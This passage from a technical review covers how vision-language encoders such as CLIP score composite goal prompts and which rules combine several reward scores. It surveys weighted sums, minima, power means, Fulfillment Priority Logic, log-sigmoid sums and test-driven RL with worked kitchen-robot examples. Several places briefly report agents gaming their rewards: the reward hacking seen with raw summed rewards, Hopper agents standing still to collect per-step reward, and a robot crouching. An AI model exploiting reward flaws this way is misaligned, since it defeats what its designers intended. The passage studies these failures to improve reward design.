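Long prompts have a further limit if an encoder builds its embedding by adding up vectors for the parts. With $k$ parts, replacing one lowers the cosine between the old and new embeddings by only about $1/k$, so changing one goal in a prompt with ten lowers it by about 0.1. The effect shrinks further with each level of nesting. In Lo's simulations with 512 dimensions and two parts per level, swaps could be distinguished from noise only down to the second level. Lo acknowledges that the proof for a finite number of dimensions is missing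 a step.

Lo also measured how far apart 18 text encoders place a sentence such as "a red car and a blue dog" and its colour-swapped version. For one of the larger CLIP models, the average distance was 0.293, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.96. The difference between an image's scores for the two sentences cannot exceed the distance between them. Across 14 models, accuracy was lower in the SugarCrepe categories with smaller distances. The correlation was 0.99, but it was calculated from averages over just five categories.

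Swapped sentences could be placed farther apart. Sentences with the same meaning have to stay close together, which limits the distance, but every model used only about 25 to 35% of the separation that remained available. Lo concludes that the current obstacle is the training objective and the way encoders build their embeddings, not a shortage of dimensions.

### What happens as the sentence grows

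Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much accuracy an encoder loses by scoring a whole caption instead of its parts. They turned annotations of 5,000 photographs into captions with a known number $N$ of objects, attributes and relations. For each caption $c$ they made $N$ false versions $\tilde c_i$, each with one element replaced, such as a chair for a sofa. They also wrote a short caption $d_i$ for each element, such as "There is a sofa in the image", and a false version $\tilde d_i$ with the same replacement. With $s(I,c)$ for the similarity of image and caption, the advantage of splitting is

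$$\Delta = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[s(I,d_i) > s(I,\tilde d_i)\bigr] - \mathbf{1}\bigl[s(I,c) > s(I,\tilde c_i)\text{ for all } i\bigr].$$

The product is 1 if the encoder gets every short comparison right, and the other term is 1 if the whole caption scores higher than all its false versions. The table shows the average advantage in percentage points. NegCLIP and CE-CLIP are CLIP models retrained on false captions that closely resemble the true ones.

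| Encoder | Objects and attributes | Objects and relations | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 2.4 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| BLIP-L | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 11.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| NegCLIP | −2.7 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| CE-CLIP | −20.3 | −5.0 | −5.7 |

Splitting helped every encoder without this retraining, including Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a large model from 2026. The results may understate the advantage, because with four elements, random guessing would pick the right whole caption one time in five but get all four short comparisons right only one time in sixteen.

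The test doesn't measure swaps, though, because the replacements are always things absent from the image's annotations. An encoder could reject many of the false captions just by detecting a wrong word, as in the control task in *ReCLIP*.

Gandhi and colleagues also found that accuracy on each kind of element falls mainly when a caption contains more elements of that kind. In captions with all three kinds, each additional attribute lowered attribute accuracy by 2.6 to 4.1 points, depending on the encoder, while additional objects slightly raised it. A prompt that specifies the colours of five mugs should therefore lead to more colour errors than one that specifies the colour of a single mug among five objects.

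### Agents trained on composite prompts

Rahman and Wachs, in *Inference-Based Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on composite prompts in two modified versions of the pole-balancing task CartPole. At each step, their framework, InfeRL, uses CLIP to compare a short run of images with the prompt and gives the agent the cosine similarity as its reward.

In one version, the background has a fire icon on the left and a water droplet on the right. The prompt describes a cart with an upright pole, directly under the fire and far from the droplet. Agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, often moved towards the fire, but balancing the pole sometimes conflicted with reaching the right position, and the agent became unstable. The other version has fire, rain and two umbrellas, and one of its prompts describes the cart as "under the right umbrella, far from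 the fire and out of the rain" with the pole upright. Agents frequently reached the right-hand umbrella, but some stopped under the left one.

These results are qualitative. Rahman and Wachs trained with five random seeds and watched ten episodes per trained agent, but they give no success rates for the composite goals. They report how many episodes the agents took to solve each version (about 300 and 360 with PPO), but not whether a solution requires the cart to be in the right place. *Intent-Based Reward Inference for Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, an abstract on the same framework, claims that it can handle multi-objective instructions involving spatial reasoning, which is more than these observations support.

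The agents may not have learned to balance from the sentence. In the plain version of CartPole, Rahman and Wachs ranked the same episodes by CLIP's total reward and by the true reward, then measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for complete agreement. τ was 0.981 for the prompt "keep the pole upright" and 0.979 for a prompt saying that the pole had fallen and was lying flat. This is probably because an episode ends when the pole falls and CLIP's cosines are usually positive, so an agent that keeps the pole up longer collects more reward whatever the prompt. Opposite prompts for a walking robot also produced nearly the same agreement with the true reward (0.859 for walking upright and 0.876 for lying collapsed, on episodes from partly trained agents).

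The agents' positions are better evidence about the prompt. The icons stay in the picture wherever the cart goes, so an encoder that registered only which things were present would give the agent no reason to move towards one of them. Agents often reached the named icon, which suggests that CLIP picks up some information about which things are near or under others. The mistakes with the left umbrella fit Subramanian and colleagues' finding that CLIP barely distinguishes left from right. The phrase "the right umbrella" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the correct one.

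In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), agents trained with CLIP rewards from composite prompts made no progress on any of three tasks in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds drawn with simple shapes. The paper used CLIP as a comparison for its own method, which builds reward machines. Each prompt listed several achievements. One said that the agent, a red triangle, had picked up both keys, opened both doors and reached the goal room. The researchers also used the projection of Rocamonde and colleagues, with a baseline sentence saying that the agent was far from the goal, had not picked up any key and had not opened any door.

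Creus Castanver and colleagues suspect that CLIP is poor at spatial reasoning and at interpreting such abstract images. Both explanations are plausible, since Rocamonde and colleagues had already found that success could depend on realistic textures, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. The experiment also didn't include a run with a single goal per prompt, so it doesn't show how much the composite wording hurt performance. Two of the tasks were also so hard that agents using only the task's own reward, or a curiosity bonus, made no progress either.

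The baseline sentence may have made matters worse. Like the prompt, it mentions keys, doors and the goal, and it differs mainly in the word "not". An encoder that largely ignores negation places the two sentences close together, so the direction from one to the other, which the projection uses, has little to do with the task.

### Changing the encoder or the judge

One response is to retrain the encoder on captions that differ only in word order, attributes or negation. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports gains on NegBench's search test for all the models it retrained. The combined search score rose from 326 to 362 for standard CLIP and from 427 to 438 for SmartCLIP, a stronger model. Sammani and colleagues' objection to search-based measures also applies to these gains. Of the 18 text encoders in Lo's comparison, NegCLIP, which was retrained with swapped captions, used the largest share of the available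 separation, but that was only 35%.

Retraining has drawbacks. In Gandhi and colleagues' captions with all three kinds of element, each additional relation lowered NegCLIP's accuracy on relations by 7.1 points, compared with 1.7 to 3.0 for the encoders without such retraining. Gandhi and colleagues also cite work from 2024 that found researchers had overstated the benefits, because benchmarks don't check whether a retrained model still accepts harmless rewordings. *Not Just What's There* warns that retraining can damage what CLIP already does well, and adds a separate module for negation instead. Sammani and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and shift its embeddings along a direction they associate with negation. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) proposes its own retraining method but still calls attribute binding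 a persistent bottleneck.

Another option is to keep CLIP's encoders but compare every word token with every image patch, instead of reducing each sentence and image to a single vector. Kang and colleagues do this and train a small neural network to turn the resulting grid of similarities into a score. They report improvements on a range of benchmarks.

A generative judge also avoids the single vector, because it processes the words and the image together. The designer can ask, "Is the mug on the shelf and the drawer closed?" and give a reward only if the answer is yes. If the judge is accurate, this ensures that both goals are met, which an averaging encoder cannot do. But an agent that has shelved the mug and left the drawer open receives the same zero reward as one that has done nothing. Such judges are also slow and make mistakes.

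### Splitting the sentence

The designer can also split the prompt and score each goal separately. This loses no information for the mug and the drawer, since neither goal depends on the other. It fails when the parts must refer to the same object. Suppose the designer splits "the red mug is on the shelf" into "there is a red mug" and "there is a mug on the shelf". A kitchen with a red mug on the table and a blue mug on the shelf meets both descriptions but not the original goal.

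Subramanian and colleagues dealt with this by restoring the relations with rules. Their system finds the object in a picture that a phrase refers to, given a set of boxes around the candidates. A parser splits the phrase into nouns and relations. CLIP scores each box separately against each noun phrase, which gives a probability $p(i)$ that box $i$ shows, say, "the mug" and a probability $q(j)$ that box $j$ shows "the kettle". For "the mug to the right of the kettle", the system then computes

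$$p'(i) \propto p(i)\sum_j r(i,j)\,q(j),$$

where $r(i,j)$ is 1 if the centre of box $i$ is to the right of the centre of box $j$, and otherwise 0. Suppose a kettle stands between two mugs, and CLIP gives these probabilities:

| Box, from left to right | "The mug" | "The kettle" | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left mug | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Kettle | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Right mug | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.97 |

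CLIP scored the wrong mug slightly higher, and the rule corrected the error. The rules cover seven relations (left, right, above, below, bigger, smaller and inside) and require a box around every relevant object. A system like this could identify for an agent which umbrella is on the right, but someone has to write a rule for each new kind of relation.

A less demanding compromise is to split the sentence but also keep the whole. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries this with SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. It uses an ordinary parser to divide a caption such as "a red cube and a blue sphere" into pairs of object and attribute, and keeps the full caption alongside them. Subramanian and colleagues likewise multiply the result of their rules by CLIP's score for the whole phrase. Including the full sentence provides some check on how the parts fit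 together, but only as far as the encoder can represent that relationship.

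## Rules for combining separate scores

After scoring the mug and drawer goals separately, the designer of the kitchen robot needs a combination rule, a formula that turns the two scores into one reward. Combination rules differ mainly in compensation, the extent to which a high score on one goal makes up for a low score on another. A rule balances the goals as intended only if their scores are on comparable scales, and raw cosine similarities often aren't.

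### Putting the scores on one scale

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to grade image captions in *CLIPScore*. They never saw a negative cosine similarity, and the values generally ranged from about 0 to 0.4.

Averages can move much less than that during training. In *ReCAST*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image generator on four rewards at once. The table shows averages over five sets of fixed weights.

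| Reward | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity to the prompt | 0.271 | 0.313 | 0.042 |
| HPSv2 (learned human preference) | 0.195 | 0.288 | 0.093 |
| PickScore (learned human preference) | 0.773 | 0.888 | 0.115 |
| Correct text in the image | 0.129 | 0.893 | 0.764 |

The text reward accounts for 75% of the total increase and CLIP similarity for 4%. The generator started out bad at writing text, so the difference isn't all due to scale. But in a sum with equal weights, the score that can change most, for whatever reason, has the most influence on what the agent learns. A high starting level has no such effect, because adding a constant to a score raises every policy's return by the same amount if all episodes have the same length.

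Suppose the cosine similarity for the mug goal is 0.20 when the mug is on the floor and 0.30 when it is on the shelf, while the similarity for the drawer goal is 0.24 when the drawer is open and 0.26 when it is closed. In a plain sum, putting the mug on the shelf adds 0.10 to the reward and closing the drawer adds 0.02, so the mug goal gets five times the weight of the drawer goal, even if the designer thought they were weighted equally.

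Products have a different problem with raw cosines. Suppose now that both cosines run from 0.20 to 0.30.

| Goals met | Product of raw cosines | Share of the full gain | Product after rescaling to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.040 | 0% | 0 |
| One | 0.060 | 40% | 0 |
| Both | 0.090 | 100% | 1 |

Meeting one of the two goals gives 40% of the full gain under the product of raw cosines and 50% under a plain sum, so the product is barely a conjunction. Hessel and colleagues multiply their cosines by 2.5 to stretch them over the range from 0 to 1. Doing so here would leave the share at 40%, because the products for zero, one and two goals met would become 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5625.

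The designer has to subtract the floor as well. If $c_{\text{lo}}$ is the typical cosine of images that fail the goal and $c_{\text{hi}}$ that of images that meet it, the rescaled score is

$$x = \frac{c - c_{\text{lo}}}{c_{\text{hi}} - c_{\text{lo}}},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. This takes a few example images for every goal, because the band can shift with the wording. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the untrained generator's average CLIP score was 0.271 on prompts asking for text in the image and 0.240 on prompts about arrangements of objects. That gap of 0.031 is about three quarters of the whole increase from training, although some of it may arise because the generator follows one kind of prompt better. The cut-off also has a price. An agent whose scenes all fall below $c_{\text{lo}}$ gets a score of 0 for each of them and can't tell which is closer to the goal.

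Baumli and colleagues' probabilities also rescale the score, using a list of other descriptions instead of example images. A system can learn the temperature in such a formula from data. *IntentScore* (2026), which rates possible next actions for agents that operate a computer, divides its cosine by a learned temperature. This division multiplies the score by a constant, like the factor of 2.5, and changes the score's shape only if a softmax or similar curve follows. Some training methods for language and image models instead normalise each score within a group of answers to the same prompt.

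None of this can correct a score that ranks scenes wrongly. If the goal is a mug on the shelf but the encoder gives a mug on the floor a higher cosine similarity, any rescaling that preserves order will still score the mug on the floor higher. *GIFT* (2026), which infers rewards in new situations from the similarity between objects, reports the same limit for thresholds, which could not correct the high errors of its visual and language baselines.

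### Weighted sums

From here on, suppose that the scores $m$ and $d$ share a 0 to 1 scale and that the arm can leave the kitchen in one of three states. In A, the mug is neatly on the shelf but the drawer is almost fully open. B is halfway on both, and C is the reverse of A.

| Kitchen | $m$ | $d$ | Mean | Minimum | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
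| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

A weighted sum is

$$R = w\,m + (1-w)\,d,$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues describe hand-set weights of this kind as the standard recipe for training image generators. The sum gives the agent a steady training signal, since any improvement on either goal pays at a fixed rate, even when the other goal is nowhere near met. For the same reason it allows full compensation.

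A designer who wants B might look for weights that rank it first. B beats A when $0.5 > 0.2 + 0.7w$, so $w$ must be below 0.43. B beats C when $0.5 > 0.9 - 0.7w$, so $w$ must be above 0.57, and no $w$ meets both conditions. On a graph of $m$ against $d$, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum can never rank such a point first. If B scored 0.6 on both goals, it would lie above the line, and equal weights would select it.

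This limit concerns averages. An arm that tosses a coin to choose between A and C has an expected score of 0.55 on each goal, which is higher than B's. Someone who cares only about averages should prefer the coin toss, but someone who wants one kitchen with both jobs at least half done should not.

When goals compete directly, a weighted sum can abandon one altogether. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, illustrate this with two efforts, $b_0$ and $b_1$, each between 0 and 1, that get in each other's way:

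$$f_0 = b_0(1-\alpha b_1), \qquad f_1 = b_1(1-\alpha b_0).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the sum $f_0 + f_1$ reaches its maximum of 1 when one effort is 1 and the other is 0, so one goal scores 1 and the other scores 0. The product and the minimum are highest when both efforts are 0.5 and each goal scores 0.25. El Mabsout and colleagues conclude that when goals compete, a linear rule acts more like "or" than "and". In this example, though, the balanced scores add up to 0.5, half the maximum sum.

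In practice, designers watch what the agent does and adjust the weights. El Mabsout and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning experts said they designed rewards by trial and error. In the kitchen example above, designers adjusting $w$ this way would see the arm switch from C to A as $w$ passed 0.5, with no value in between that gave B.

Chen and colleagues kept the weighted sum but varied the weights as each image was generated. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step, fixing the layout first and the details later. A reward for correct text can distinguish good from bad images early on, whereas rewards for fine detail become informative only near the end. Their method, ReCAST, keeps each reward's total weight the same but puts more of it on the steps where that reward is most informative. In the experiment with text prompts, the weighted total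 of the rewards reached 2.920 with ReCAST and 2.867 with constant weights, and ReCAST had the higher total in 11 of 15 matched runs. In a second experiment, on arrangements of objects, the two methods tied on the training rewards. Because ReCAST still adds the rewards together, a high score on one can still compensate for a low score on another.

### The minimum

The minimum, $R = \min(m, d)$, does not let a high score on one goal make up for a low score on the other. At A, raising the mug's score from 0.9 to 1 leaves the reward unchanged, while raising the drawer's score increases the reward by the same amount. B ranks first, with a reward of 0.5 against 0.2 for both alternatives.

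The drawback of taking the minimum is a poor training signal. If both scores start at 0 and the arm discovers how to shelve the mug, $m$ rises to 1 but the minimum stays at 0, so the agent gets no reward for what it did. It earns nothing until it makes progress on both goals in the same episode. With ten goals, nine of the scores usually have no effect on the reward at any given moment.

When the reward is the minimum of several scores, one impossible goal can keep the agent from learning the others, because progress on them doesn't raise the reward. For example, Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid robot may have been physically unable to stand on one leg. If its reward had been the minimum of the scores for standing on one leg and raising its arms, it might never have learned to raise its arms either.

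A designer can reduce this problem by adding a small fraction of the mean to the minimum. With $\min(m,d) + 0.1 \times \text{mean}$, shelving the mug in a kitchen where both scores are 0 raises the reward from 0 to 0.05, and B still scores higher than A (0.55 versus 0.255).

The minimum also depends heavily on the scale of each score. If the mug's cosine runs from 0.20 to 0.30 and the drawer's from 0.31 to 0.35, the minimum of the raw cosines is always the mug's, so the drawer's score never affects the reward.

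### Products and geometric means

With a product, $R = m\,d$, the reward gained by improving one goal's score is proportional to the other goal's score. In kitchen A, raising the drawer's score by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward, while raising the mug's score by 0.1 adds only 0.02. The agent therefore gains more from improving the lower-scoring goal, but it still gains from improving the other one unless a score is exactly 0.

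The product of scores below 1 shrinks as goals are added. Ten goals at 0.9 each give 0.35, and ten at 0.5 give about 0.001. The geometric mean, $(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n}$, corrects for this by taking the $n$th root of the product, so the same two cases give 0.9 and 0.5.

Taking a root never changes which of two scenes has the higher reward, but it can change which policy is best, because the agent maximises average reward over episodes. For example, it can change whether a policy that perfectly meets both goals half the time and neither the other half ranks above one that always scores 0.6 on both.

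| Policy | Average product | Average geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.6 on both | 0.36 | 0.60 |

An agent trained on the product learns to take risks that one trained on the geometric mean learns to avoid. The geometric mean is also very sensitive close to 0. When $m$ is 0.9, increasing $d$ from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the geometric mean from 0.095 to 0.134, about eight times as much as it raises the arithmetic mean. Near 0, the geometric mean therefore amplifies any noise in the drawer's score.

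Under both rules, a high score on one goal can still partly make up for a low score on another. Kitchen A has a geometric mean of 0.42, which beats a kitchen with 0.4 on both goals. To give one goal more importance, the designer raises its score to a power, because multiplying it by a constant would scale every product equally.

### The power mean and Fulfillment Priority Logic

The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family, the power mean. For the mug and the drawer it is

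$$R_p = \left(\frac{m^p + d^p}{2}\right)^{1/p},$$

and with more goals it averages all their $p$th powers in the same way. For $p = 0$, where the formula itself breaks down, its limit is the geometric mean. Lowering $p$ reduces compensation smoothly. For two goals, an improvement in $d$ is worth $(m/d)^{1-p}$ times as much as an equally small improvement in $m$. The table gives the results for kitchen A. Kitchen B scores 0.5 for every $p$.

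| $p$ | Name | Reward for A | Value of improving the drawer, relative to the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.42 | 4.5 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.33 | 20 |
| −2 | | 0.28 | 91 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.20 | Unlimited |

B beats A for every $p$ below about 0.6. One version of Hessel and colleagues' metric takes the harmonic mean of a caption's match to the image and its match to human-written captions. The factor of 2.5 does matter there, because it keeps the image score from being the smaller of the two merely due to its scale.

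El Mabsout and colleagues built Fulfillment Priority Logic on the power mean. The designer represents how well each objective is fulfilled as a value between 0 and 1, then joins these values in a formula. "And" is a power mean with $p$ at most 0, "not" turns $x$ into $1-x$, and "or" follows from the other two. With $p = 0$, "mug or drawer" gives 0.72 for A and 0.5 for B, because one job done well is now enough.

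The logic also has priority offsets. For a positive offset $\delta$, an objective's fulfillment becomes

$$\frac{x+\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, a fulfillment of 0 counts as 0.33, while a fulfillment of 1 still counts as 1. An unmet objective with an offset therefore lowers the conjunction less, so the agent gains more by working on the others first. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad, getting near the pad has no offset. Precise positioning, leg contact and landing have an offset of 0.1, and saving fuel has an offset of 0.5.

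Unlike the "and" of ordinary logic, this one gives different results depending on how the objectives are grouped. Take three objectives with fulfillments of 1, 1 and 0.25 and $p = 0$. Joining the two perfect ones first and then adding the third gives 0.5. Joining one perfect objective with the 0.25 first gives 0.71, and joining all three at once gives 0.63. A designer who adds brackets for readability therefore also changes the weights. As in logic, joining an objective with itself leaves it unchanged, which the product would not do (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). A high output also guarantees a minimum fulfillment for each objective.

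El Mabsout and colleagues apply the formula to long-run values rather than to the reward at each step. Their algorithm, Balanced Policy Gradient, learns the expected return for each objective separately, multiplies it by $1-\gamma$ so that it lies between 0 and 1, and adjusts the policy to raise the formula's output. The agent can therefore accept a temporary loss on one objective for a later gain. But an arm that fully meets the mug goal half the time and the drawer goal the other half scores about 0.5 on each, the same as an arm that always half-meets both.

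Errors in the learned values can make the wrong objective look neglected, so the algorithm also pulls its estimates towards the returns the agent has observed. In a test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this reduced the average error after 38,000 steps from 0.627 to 0.146.

The abstract claims up to 500% better sample efficiency than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The text gives step counts for CrossQ and DDPG, two algorithms that Balanced Policy Gradient builds on, but not for SAC. The claim can therefore rest only on a plot of how many steps each run needed.

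| Task and target | Balanced Policy Gradient | CrossQ | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, reward of 200 | 20,000 steps | 36,000 | 128,000 |
| Hopper, reward of 2,000 | 27,400 steps | 66,600 | 154,400 |

Against CrossQ, the stronger competitor, the algorithm needed 44% fewer steps on LunarLander and 59% fewer on Hopper. El Mabsout and colleagues measured all this with the benchmarks' original rewards rather than their own. They also report that their agents' final performance was lower, so the advantage is in learning speed.

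In a further comparison on Hopper, agents trained with the logic earned an average of 2,289 on the original reward after 48,000 steps, compared with 750 for agents trained without it. Agents without the logic often collected about 1,000 by standing still, because the original reward adds a fixed amount for each step. Under the logical formula, standing still had a fulfillment of 0.000038. However, the formula also required every limb to move forward, which the original reward did not, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the combining rule from the effect of this added requirement.

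All of these objectives were hand-written functions of simulator quantities such as angles, speeds and torques. El Mabsout and colleagues stress that each fulfillment must faithfully represent what the designer means by partial success. A cosine similarity from a text encoder would need careful rescaling to come close to that.

### Adding log-sigmoids

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for combining scores from the probability that an answer is good in every respect. The scores come from reward models, which learn to score a language model's answers from pairs in which people have marked the better one. Applying the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ to the difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that people prefer the first.

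Wang and colleagues call an answer good on goal $i$ if people would prefer it to a reference answer with score $r_i^{\text{ref}}$. Their combined reward is

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\bigl(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

Each $\sigma$ is the probability that the answer is good on one goal. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgements on different goals are independent given the question and answer, that product is the probability that the answer is good on every goal.

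They compare two answers that a sum of raw scores cannot tell apart.

| Answer | Probability helpful | Probability harmless | Sum of raw scores (relative to the references) | Probability both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

During training, a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. At the standard penalty strength used in this example, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^u$, up to a common factor. The new rule therefore multiplies the ratio of the balanced answer's probability to the lopsided one's by about 1.8, while the raw sum leaves that ratio unchanged.

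The slope of $\log\sigma$ is the probability that the goal is not met, so each goal's weight in training falls as the goal becomes more likely to be met. For the lopsided answer, the weights are 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. The falling weight also leaves little incentive for tiny gains. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference makes an answer about ten times as likely under the raw score, but only about 1% more likely under the transformed one.

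In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and used them to train a version of Google's PaLM 2. They compared the transformed sum with the best weighted sum they found after trying nine different weights. An answer counted as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both goals. The transformed sum did better whether they trained the model or just generated up to 191 answers and picked the one with the highest combined reward.

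Light training and picking from a fixed set of answers both leave less room to exploit faults in a reward model, so Wang and colleagues attribute the gains in these cases mainly to the conjunction. With heavier training, the raw sum led to reward hacking and the gap widened. The larger judge learned from the same kind of preference data as the smaller models, so it may share some of their errors.

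The designer still sets priorities, but with references instead of weights. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that score level off sooner, and training then concentrates on harmlessness. The choice of references needs some care. In a test on helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the separate reference for each prompt with a constant of 0 and got worse results than with the raw score.

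When both scores are far below their references, a gain on one goal can again compensate for a loss on the other, because $\log\sigma(x)$ is almost equal to $x$ and the rule reduces to a plain sum. The agent then improves whichever goal is easier. The rule also assumes that the goals are independent, so a goal stated twice counts twice. For example, if a designer writes "the mug is on the shelf" and "the shelf has a mug on it" as separate goals, and each has a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.25, although the true probability of both is 0.5.

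A version of this rule already exists for text similarity. *CURVE* (Ogino, Toizumi and Ito, 2025) trained an agent to correct the brightness and contrast of photographs. For each kind of object in a photograph, the paper computed the photograph's cosine similarity to a positive description ("a good photo of" the object), $c_{\text{pos}}$, and to one negative description of a bad, blacked-out photo, $c_{\text{neg}}$. It then averaged a quantity equivalent to $\log\sigma(c_{\text{pos}} - c_{\text{neg}})$ over the objects. The agent's reward at each step was the increase in this average, times 200.

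Ogino and colleagues put raw cosines into the formula, and the curve is almost straight over their narrow range. Raising the gap between the two cosines from −0.1 to 0 adds 0.051, and raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.049. The rule is therefore close to a plain average of the gaps. If the cosines were divided by a temperature of 0.01, the same changes would add 9.3 and 0.69. The agent would then earn far more by fixing a description that fits badly than by improving one that already fits.

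The plain average may have done little harm here, since better lighting tends to help every object in a photograph. The method came first or second on both image-quality measures for three sets of low-light photographs, but the paper did not test other ways of combining the descriptions.

### Thresholds and constraints

A designer who only needs each job done well enough can set a threshold for every score and give a reward of 1 when all of them are met. With both thresholds at 0.5, only B gets the reward. With both at 0.6, none of the three kitchens does, and the agent learns nothing from them. The designer could provide some signal by giving a reward of 1 for each threshold met, but at 0.6, A and C would then get 1 and B would get 0. Raising the thresholds from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore moves B from the highest reward to the lowest.

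Another option is to maximise one score while requiring a minimum value for the other, for example maximising $m$ with $d$ at least 0.4. This rules out A, and B then beats C. The designer sets an acceptable drawer score and doesn't have to decide how much a gain in one score is worth in terms of the other.

Many algorithms enforce a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda$ that changes during training. The agent maximises

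$$m + \lambda\,(d - 0.4),$$

and the algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the average $d$ is below 0.4 and lowers it when the average is above. At any moment, however, this is a weighted sum, so it can't put B first. Below $\lambda = 1$ the agent prefers A, and above it C. Training may swing between the two or settle on a mixture. Producing A in five episodes out of seven and C in the other two gives an average $d$ of exactly 0.4 and an average $m$ of 0.7. This meets the constraint and beats B's 0.5, yet every single kitchen has one job badly done. If the designer needs the drawer at 0.4 in every episode, the constraint has to apply to each episode and not to the average.

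According to Chen and colleagues, Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, uses a Lagrange multiplier to balance helpfulness and harmlessness in a language model. The threshold for a constraint can be hard to find. Wang and colleagues note that Moskovitz and colleagues, who used constraints for language models in the same year, had to consult the true objective to find theirs.

### Strict priority and test-driven training

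Under a strict priority order, a lower-ranked goal matters only when two outcomes tie on every higher-ranked one. If the mug comes first, A beats B and B beats C. Continuous scores almost never tie, so the drawer hardly ever matters. For example, a kitchen with $m = 0.90$ and $d = 0$ beats one with $m = 0.89$ and $d = 1$. Strict priority over such scores also violates continuity, one of the axioms in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, so no single reward can represent it exactly.

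Thresholds make the order usable by creating ties. If any mug score of 0.5 or more counts as good enough, A and B tie on the mug, and B ranks higher because it has the better drawer score.

Yu, Wu and Ke, in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, combine thresholds with a priority order. The designer writes pass-fail tests, which define success, and indicative tests, which return a number and guide learning. Both apply to a whole episode. The algorithm compares two episodes in these steps:

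1. If both pass every pass-fail test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests wins.
3. If they pass equally many, the algorithm goes through the tests from the one with the lowest pass rate so far to the one with the highest, and the first difference decides.
4. If there is still no difference, it compares the indicative tests, starting with the one on which the agent has made least progress.

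A small network then learns to turn the indicative results into a return that agrees with these comparisons. A second network divides that return into rewards for each step, and an ordinary algorithm such as SAC trains the agent on them. The agent still learns from one number per step, but the designer doesn't set any weights. The learned return only approximates the strict order.

Yu and colleagues prove that this kind of training brings the agent closer to passing all the tests if episodes closer to full success always receive at least as high a return as those further away. The algorithm can't measure that closeness, so it relies on the comparison steps, which may rank episodes incorrectly. For example, with both thresholds at 0.5, kitchen A ranks above a kitchen that scores 0.49 on both goals because A passes one test, even though the other kitchen needs only a tiny improvement to pass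 both.

One of their experiments involves a simulated two-legged robot that should run fast with its torso upright and high enough off the ground. The benchmark's own reward mixes a sum and a product:

$$R = \frac{3\,\text{stand} + \text{upright}}{4}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{move} + 1}{6}.$$

Agents trained on this reward kept the torso upright but not high enough, although height has three times the weight of uprightness. The formula can reward crouching. For example, if crouching raises an upright robot's "move" score from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers its "stand" score from 1 to 0.8, its reward increases from 0.58 to 0.64. When tests replaced this formula, the robot ran about as fast and met the requirements for both posture and height, although all its measurements fluctuated more during training.

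Yu and colleagues ran ten seeds on each of four tasks from the same benchmark suite. With SAC, their method matched or beat training on the original rewards, though it learned more slowly at first because it also had to learn the reward. With PPO, it did about as well as the original rewards on some tasks and much worse on others.

Yu and colleagues built their tests from the components of the benchmark's own rewards, so the objectives came from exact simulator measurements, as they did with Fulfillment Priority Logic. A designer with only text scores would have to find a threshold for each description, and a scoring error near it could turn a fail into a pass and change which of two episodes wins.

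## Goals that must hold together, at some time, or in order

Most of the rules above combine scores from a single moment, but an episode has many. When a designer asks for the mug to be on the shelf and the drawer to be closed, the two goals may have to hold throughout the episode, at the end, together at some moment, or at different moments. Each reading of "and" needs its own reward, and several also require a memory of what has already happened.

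### What "and" can mean over an episode

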